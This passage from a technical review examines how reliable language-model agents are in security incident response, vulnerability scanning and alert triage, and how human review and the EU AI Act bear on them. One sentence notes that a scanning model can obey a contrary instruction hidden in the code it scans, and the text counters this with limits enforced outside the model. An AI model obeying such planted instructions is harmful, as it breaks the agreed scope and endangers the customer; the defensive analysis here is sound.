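The paper presents the first three predictions as similar, but they score 0.55, well below the threshold in the experiments, so the system abstains. It then uses the simulated copy to test the action it would otherwise have taken, which is isolating the database server. Suppose this shuts down the whole website, and the attack works again once the server is reconnected. The system adds this outcome to the prompt, and the model proposes three new actions that deal with the search page itself. (A prediction can be a fraction if it averages several simulated recoveries.) The new predictions score 0.98, so the system chooses to take the page offline.

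### What the threshold guarantees

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it doesn't reduce the expected time to recovery. Examples are patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist and shutting down a server unrelated to the attack. Here, "bad action" means a hallucinated action.

To set the threshold, a team collects n sets of candidates in which the action with the shortest prediction is known to be bad. It also chooses κ, the highest acceptable chance of acting in such a case. The team ranks the n consistency scores from lowest to highest, and the threshold is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the n sets and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, then

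$$P(\text{the system acts, given that its preferred action is bad}) \le \kappa$$

Hammar and colleagues used 100 bad sets and a κ of 0.05, which gives position 96. A new bad set is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing above the 96th score is 5/101, or just under 5%. A stricter κ of 0.001 would require at least 999 bad sets, and with fewer the system would always abstain. Hammar and colleagues checked their examples by hand, so reaching that number could take a lot of work.

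The guarantee doesn't limit the share of bad actions among those the system takes. That share also depends on how often the preferred action is bad (h) and how often the system acts when it is good (g):

$$\text{share of bad actions} = \frac{h\kappa}{h\kappa + (1-h)g}$$

Suppose h is 20% and κ is 5%. If the system acts on half of its good choices (g = 50%), 2.4% of its actions are bad and a decision takes 2.4 rounds on average. If it acts on only a tenth of them, 11% of its actions are bad and a decision takes 11 rounds. These figures assume that feedback doesn't improve the candidates. Raising the threshold lowers both κ and g, so it prevents more bad actions but requires more feedback. It reduces the share of actions that are bad only if κ falls proportionally more than g.

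The idea comes from *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for getting models to say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. The method counts how many of the sampled answers match and sets the threshold for that score using both right and wrong answers. Its guarantee limits the average chance that the model answers and is wrong. With 100 calibration questions and a 5% limit, the threshold may let through at most four wrong answers. A model could meet that limit by answering only 10% of questions and getting half of those wrong, so a team should also check accuracy among the answers the model gives.

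Both guarantees require calibration examples that resemble the cases the system will handle. In incident response, attacks change over time. Each abstention also adds feedback to the prompt, and the calibration sets may not represent prompts that contain feedback.

### Whether feedback leads to agreement

A second result concerns how quickly the model learns from feedback. Regret is the total benefit lost by not choosing the best action in each of K rounds. Hammar and colleagues show that the expected regret is at most

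$$C\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|\,K \ln K}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and C is a constant. Dividing by K shows that the average loss per round falls towards zero as the rounds continue. If there is a single best action, the candidates eventually converge on it and the system stops abstaining.

The proof makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the model chooses each action with exactly the probability that that action is best, given the evidence so far. The second is that each trial returns a numerical measure of the action's benefit that is correct on average. The experiments used written feedback, so they didn't literally meet the second assumption.

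The bound is also too loose to be useful during an incident. With the values used in the paper's plot (C = 1 and ten possible actions), it allows an average loss of 1.2 actions per round after 20 rounds and 0.26 after 1,000. In the experiments, regret levelled off after about eight rounds. Hammar and colleagues suggest that an operator stop the loop if the candidates still disagree after a few rounds.

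### Tests on 25 incidents

The experiments used logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, including ransomware and denial-of-service attacks. The model had to propose actions until the attack was contained, its scope was known, the evidence was preserved, the attacker was removed, the system was protected against a repeat attack and services were running again. The researchers wrote the reference plans by hand.

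A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuned for incident response, took an average of 12.0 actions to recover from an incident over five evaluations with different random seeds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models that are all now out of date, took 16.2. The comparison favours the smaller model because it had special training and received feedback when its predictions disagreed.

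Much of the improvement came from predicting outcomes. With neither predictions nor feedback, the average rose from 12 to 21 actions. The researchers' earlier method used predictions without feedback or abstention, and averaged 13.5 actions on the same datasets (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025, *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*). Feedback and abstention may therefore have saved only one or two actions, although the comparison is imperfect because the earlier method also looked up threat information online.

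Abstention had a clearer effect on bad actions. Removing it raised their rate from 2% to 6%. If the errors were independent, a 12-action plan would contain at least one bad action 22% of the time at the 2% rate and 52% of the time at the 6% rate.

The 2% rate is higher than the guarantee implies. If only 5% of bad choices passed the threshold, a 6% rate should have fallen to about 0.3% before any retries. Each retry adds another chance of error, but the gap suggests that more than 5% of bad choices passed. The test incidents may have differed from the calibration examples, or the two rates may not measure quite the same thing.

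The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and an average of 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. Making few requests is an advantage if each one requires a trial in a simulated copy of the network, but the tests didn't measure the resources such trials would use, and the paper describes no such trials. The feedback was a written explanation of why an action would or wouldn't work. The results therefore show what good feedback can do, but they don't show whether a simulation can provide it.

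### When the model is consistently wrong

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that checking for agreement can't detect an error when the model assigns full confidence to a wrong answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They asked Qwen and Llama models science and trivia questions and took 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5. An error counted as self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the wrong answer from greedy decoding.

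Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If newer models follow this pattern, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of their errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which rates an answer as more suspicious when the samples differ in meaning. They measured how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores for self-consistent errors were almost inevitable, because these are by definition errors on which the samples agree.

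Consistent errors don't necessarily break the guarantee for security planning, because the threshold rises if they are common in the calibration examples. If more than about 5% of bad sets had identical predictions, the threshold would be 1 and the system would never act. Hammar and colleagues could use a threshold of 0.9 because at most four of their 100 bad sets scored higher. The guarantee could fail if a new kind of attack causes consistent errors that the calibration examples didn't include.

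A second model may catch some of these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on two models' internal states, which raised its score for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. The detector needs access to both models' internal states, which hosted services don't usually provide. Different models can also share an error, as when all six missed the same WordPress flaw.

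### Why temperature zero hides the warning

Abstaining when samples disagree requires randomness, because without it every sample would be the same. Suppose that one token decides whether to isolate a server or keep monitoring it, and that the model gives these options probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. Three samples will include both options 72% of the time at that temperature, but only 31% of the time at a temperature of 0.2. Greedy decoding always chooses to isolate the server, so the model looks certain even though it gave monitoring a 40% probability.

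Rounding wouldn't reveal this doubt either, because a 60–40 split is too far from a tie. Teams that want repeatable output can still test for disagreement at a higher temperature, then generate the final plan at a low one.

A very high temperature also causes problems, because the model's sampled actions would differ even on easy questions and the system would keep requesting feedback. The threshold is valid only for the temperature used in calibration. If a developer lowers the temperature without recalibrating, bad actions will look more consistent and more of them will pass. Models that accept only the default temperature of 1 can still be used this way, because their samples still vary.

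Three samples also often fail to reveal that the model is uncertain, because they usually all agree even when each has a 10% chance of differing from the model's most likely action. Fifteen samples would all agree only 21% of the time in that case, but they would take five times as much computation to generate.

### How faithful the simulated copy must be

Two follow-up studies ran recovery commands in simulated networks. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, built a copy of the network with five servers and rejected any planned action that failed there. Across three attack scenarios with 50 runs each, their system recovered the network in about 90% of runs. Two other methods based on language models, without this check, recovered it in 50% to 65% of runs.

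However, the same copy also determined whether a recovery had succeeded, a problem that some of the code-repair studies share. A command that works only in the copy would count as a success, so these results don't show how often the plans would work on a real network.

Actions tested in a copy of the network should rank in the same order as they would on the real one, even if the copy differs in some details. The ranking stays the same if every command takes twice as long in the copy. But if the copy leaves out a hospital's appointment system that depends on the database server, isolating that server will look harmless even though it would break the appointment system on the real network.

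The 2025 paper by Hammar and colleagues gives a formal condition for predictions that are accurate enough to filter out bad actions. They derived it for the model's own predictions, but the same reasoning applies to a copy that predicts outcomes:

$$\delta > 2\eta\,\|J\|_\infty\left(\|\tilde J\|_\infty + 1\right)$$

Here δ is the smallest improvement that any useful action makes to the expected recovery time. The prediction error η is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each outcome, and ranges from 0 to 2. The last two terms use the longest expected recovery time from any state, first the true value and then the predicted one.

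If every useful action saves at least one step and both of the longest times are 12 steps, η must be below 1/312, or about 0.003. Few simulations of a network under attack could be shown to be that accurate. Less accurate predictions may still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The researchers' own model apparently didn't meet it. Bad actions became less common as the researchers added candidates, but the decline was roughly linear, while the theory predicts an exponential one.

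The copy also has to reproduce an attack that the defenders may not fully understand. In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, Gao, Chen and Li (2026) had a model infer the attack from alerts, replayed that attack in a copy with 33 components, and had the model revise its guess once if the effects didn't match the evidence. The share of attack steps identified rose from 50% to 60% in the simplest scenario and from 76% to 87% in the next. In the third, the model found every step on its first guess.

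It's unclear whether the revisions also added steps that never happened. The paper reports a precision of 78% to 99%, but the recall figures in the same table match those for the guesses before revision, so the precision was probably measured before revision too. The system recovered the simulated network in 86% to 90% of trials, although it still missed 40% of the attack steps in the simplest scenario. Some steps may not matter for recovery, or the test may not detect everything the attacker left behind.

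Planning took 80 to 107 minutes, while running the chosen commands took less than two and a half minutes. Ransomware can spread within minutes, so a team would have to contain it by other means before a plan like this was ready.

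## Running with less human review: field evidence and rules

Customers who use security agents outside the laboratory have also seen results change between runs. Noumi and colleagues, who sell a penetration-testing product called Inspectra, report that two customers each repeated a scan with the same code and model version and got a different number of findings.

The paper doesn't report the counts, the number of customers who repeated a scan without noticing a difference, or whether the findings that came and went were real. It shows the problem reaches paying customers, but not how common it is. Noumi and colleagues built Inspectra and run it themselves, so they know its failures well but have an interest in presenting its design as the solution. They publish no precision or recall figures, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in their customers' systems.

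They attribute the differences to ordinary sampling. This is plausible because Inspectra doesn't set a temperature for each of its agents, but they describe no test that rules out other causes, such as a slow response from the application under attack.

### Taking decisions away from the model

Noumi and colleagues mainly recommend leaving fewer decisions to sampling. In Inspectra, fixed rules sort the customer's files before any model reads them, so every scan starts from the same list. The researchers also recommend limiting the number of turns and checking that each internal answer has the required format. At the end, ordinary code can merge duplicate findings, sort them in a fixed order and look up each severity in a table. Two runs that took different routes can then produce similar reports, but these final steps can't add a flaw that a run missed.

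They call temperature a "second-order lever", relying on the compounding limit from an earlier section. They still recommend lowering it for planning and choosing tools. Their own product doesn't do this, because they accept some variation in exchange for wider exploration.

They also think limits on time and scope should be enforced outside the model. A prompt that says "do not exceed one hour" only makes a long scan less likely. The model may ignore it through an unlucky sample, lose it when the context fills up, or follow a contrary instruction hidden in the code it is scanning. In Inspectra, every tool call passes through ordinary code that checks the target against the agreed scope, checks the remaining time, and stops the tool at its deadline.

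To choose the deadline, Noumi and colleagues assume that a search tool becomes less likely to finish in the next minute the longer it has already run. Suppose that this chance is about α/t after t minutes, that a finished search is worth v and that each minute costs c. The tool should stop when the expected gain from another minute, αv/t, falls to c:

$$t^* = \frac{\alpha v}{c}$$

If α is 0.5, a finished search is worth $60 and each minute costs $1, the tool should stop after 30 minutes, which is Inspectra's limit for its SQL injection tool. But a time limit can make results less consistent, because the tool gets through fewer tests when the server is slow. Noumi and colleagues recommend marking any area where the limit cut testing short, so that customers don't mistake an unfinished scan for a clean one.

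They introduced limits after a scan that normally took less than an hour ran for six because nothing made one tool stop. The incident is a good reason to set a deadline, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the paper doesn't report how many scans finished normally. The AISI tests described earlier do give rates, because AISI counted every run.

### How often scanners repeat a finding

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a test of the two tools on 11 real open-source web applications. Staff at Semgrep, which sells the static analyser of the same name, checked all 445 findings by hand. They judged 46 of Claude Code's 330 findings (14%) and 21 of Codex's 115 (18%) to be correct. Both tools used models that are now old.

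Semgrep then searched three of the applications three times each for missing access checks like the one in the earlier invoice example. On one application, the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. In the main test, Claude Code had reported ten such flaws in that application, all real, so the run with three findings must have missed at least seven.

This also causes trouble in flaw-tracking software, which often treats a flaw as fixed when the next scan doesn't report it. With a model-based scanner, a team may close the ticket for a flaw that is still there, then open a new one when a later scan finds it again.

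Newer models report some findings fairly consistently across repeated runs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript projects and compared the findings with those of Snyk Code, a deterministic analyser that their employer sells. Of the 158 findings that matched Snyk Code's, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, only 22 (14%) appeared in all five, and 80 appeared in just one.

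The scoring exaggerates this gap. A match required only the same type of flaw, but an unmatched finding counted as repeated only if the file and line were also the same. An unmatched finding reported at line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next therefore counted as two findings.

How often a finding recurred across runs was also a poor guide to whether it was real. All 25 runs on one project reported an SQL injection in a function that only prints the query and never sends it to a database. Another project's 25 runs all reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real.

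A clean scan is weak evidence that code has no hard-to-find flaws. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* tested 50 models ten times each on 50 publicly known flaws, chosen because models found them in some runs and not in others. The best model would find about 27 of them in a single run. It should find a larger share of ordinary flaws.

Automatic patching can also break working software. Semgrep found several cases in which an agent patched safe code and broke the page by converting special characters in the HTML twice. In *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity*, Garg (2025) recommends human review wherever precision can't be guaranteed, based on experience running such systems at the company Averlon. The advice is sensible, but Garg calls it subjective and gives no error rates to support it.

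### Letting a model close alerts

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Most of the alerts it receives are harmless, so a model that dismisses those can save a lot of work. But the team may never look at a dismissed alert again, so a wrong dismissal can let an attack continue.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network. GPT-4.1 investigated 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks, using five methods. The best method, a single short investigation, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. A majority vote of three longer investigations missed 54.2%. In the two methods that had the model review its own decision, the review changed about five correct decisions to incorrect ones for every incorrect decision it fixed.

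Across the five methods, the model wrongly dismissed an attack alert 602 times, and 211 of those misses followed searches that returned no records. It also dismissed 937 harmless alerts after empty searches. A fixed rule that sent every dismissal after an empty search to a person would have recovered 35% of the misses, but people would have had to review an additional 18% of the investigations.

Tsegai and colleagues also built a system, AIDA, in which one model challenges each decision and another judges the dispute. It requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it (pass it to an analyst). AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. However, its designers had already studied the failures on these same alerts. A much simpler method would also have missed fewer attack alerts in this sample. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the attack alerts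 and no harmless ones, so escalating only the alerts from those rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts.

Newer models do better on small tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96 of 100 alerts correctly. It caught all 50 attacks and raised false alarms on four of the 50 harmless alerts. Attacks normally make up a much smaller share of alerts. With 980 harmless alerts a day, the same 8% false alarm rate would produce about 78 false alarms a day.

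*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested alert handling in a simulation of a large internet company. Models that decided alone removed 90% of the false alarms they saw but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Using feedback as a training reward made a small model worse. Across all six training runs, it dismissed 43% to 86% of alerts from unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36% before training.

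Results improved when a fixed policy limited what the model could dismiss. The policy sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model could dismiss any other alert only if it reported at least 90% confidence. In three simulations, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions, and the model dismissed none of the other 25. However, the Wilson interval for 0 in 25 extends to 13%, and the model dismissed four attacks in three further simulations. The whole system missed 39% of the attacks in the first three simulations, although none of those misses came from the model's decisions.

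Most evidence from working security operations centres is about models that assist analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months. The most common purposes were understanding commands (31%) and writing or editing text (22%). These figures don't measure how often analysts rejected an answer, which a team would need to know before it removed human review.

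### An example with 1,000 alerts a day

The value of human review depends heavily on whether repeated runs make the same mistakes. In this invented example, a centre receives 1,000 alerts a day, 20 of them from real attacks. A model has a 95% chance of escalating each alert from a real attack and a 10% chance of escalating each harmless one. Analysts read every escalated alert, spending five minutes on each.

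On an average day the model escalates 19 attacks and 98 harmless alerts. It dismisses the other 883, including one attack. The centre could accept the dismissals without review, review only the alerts on which two runs of the model disagree, or review every dismissal.

| Review of dismissals | Attacks missed per day | Alerts people read | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 117 | 10 |
| Disagreements, if errors are independent | 0.05 | 206 | 17 |
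| Disagreements, if 80% of errors recur | 0.8 | 137 | 11 |
| Every dismissal, if reviewers are always right | 0 | 1,000 | 83 |
| Every dismissal, if reviewers catch half the missed attacks | 0.5 | 1,000 | 83 |

The two rows for disagreements also assume that reviewers are always right. At an average of one missed attack a day, the centre misses at least one on 64% of days. If errors are independent, reviewing disagreements reduces the average to one missed attack every 20 days. If 80% of errors recur in the second run, most missed attacks cause no disagreement, so nobody reviews them.

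Reviewing only the alerts on which the two runs disagree takes about eight hours per extra attack caught in either case, while reviewing every dismissal takes about 74 hours. Reviewing disagreements is the better use of time, but some of the alerts that both runs dismissed still need review.

The results of Tsegai and colleagues show how this might work with real errors. All five methods missed the same 26 attack alerts. If people had read every alert that at least one method escalated, they would have read 27% of all alerts and seen the other 199 attack alerts, along with 143 harmless ones. That would have cut the miss rate from 40.4% to 11.6%. Repeated runs of a single method would probably disagree less than the five methods did, and so would miss more attacks.

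### What human reviewers miss

The last row of the table is realistic because people tend to accept automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system didn't point out. A reviewer who reads a model's dismissals could make either error.

The effect can be very large. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion attributed to an AI system. Wrong suggestions cut the share of cases rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

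The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A security team could make this problem worse by letting analysts confirm the dismissal of an alert with one click but requiring a written explanation to reopen it.

Other studies found smaller effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online volunteers with little reason to check the advice, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at West Point, the US military academy, had about 61% lower odds of following wrong advice on easy tasks than comparable members of the public. Security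 analysts may therefore resist bad advice better than the general public, but the radiologists were experts too, and none of these studies tested analysts.

Reviewers also make mistakes without any automated advice. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure detect 85% to 90% of real attacks, while the incident-response agent it tested detected 97.1%. The comparison is rough because the analysts' range comes from general industry data, not from the cases used to test the agent. But if an agent is more accurate than its reviewer, some human overrides will replace right answers with wrong ones. Experts also disagree with each other. In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, the two experts who judged the security of generated code disagreed on about a third of the programs.

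*Trusting the Tool* cites research which found that asking people to decide before they see the model's answer reduces over-reliance. In the invented example, analysts could assess 100 randomly chosen dismissals a day without seeing the model's reasons. If they judged every one correctly, they would find a missed attack about once every nine days. These checks would catch few attacks, but over several months they would let the centre estimate the model's real miss rate.

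### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. For most of these systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so it could permit an agent that acts alone under supervision.

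Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life. It doesn't set a minimum rate of agreement between runs or a required number of repeated tests. It's therefore unclear whether a model with a steady average score would comply if its individual decisions kept changing between runs.

The article also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a model wrongly dismisses an attack and later trains on it as an example of harmless activity, it may become more likely to dismiss similar attacks. This rule may not cover a repair loop that only adds an analyser's alert to the prompt, because that doesn't change the model's parameters.

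These duties don't apply yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the 2026 amendments delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain Articles 14 and 15. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products covered by Annex I. Even then, neither article will apply directly to every high-risk product. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies only a few other articles to products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft.

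Many security tools may never come under either article. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. It can be part of a product already subject to safety law, such as a medical device, or it can have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring. Annex III also includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies.

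A program that looks for flaws in an online shop's code fits neither route. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, states that a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A recital in the original Act (explanatory text before the articles) also excludes components used only for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure.

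Whether a system counts as high-risk still depends more on its intended purpose than on the label "security tool". An agent that monitors employees for signs of data theft could count as high-risk if it evaluates their behaviour at work, since Annex III covers that use. A system that protects a water plant from intruders could too, if its maker also intends it to prevent dangerous changes in pressure.
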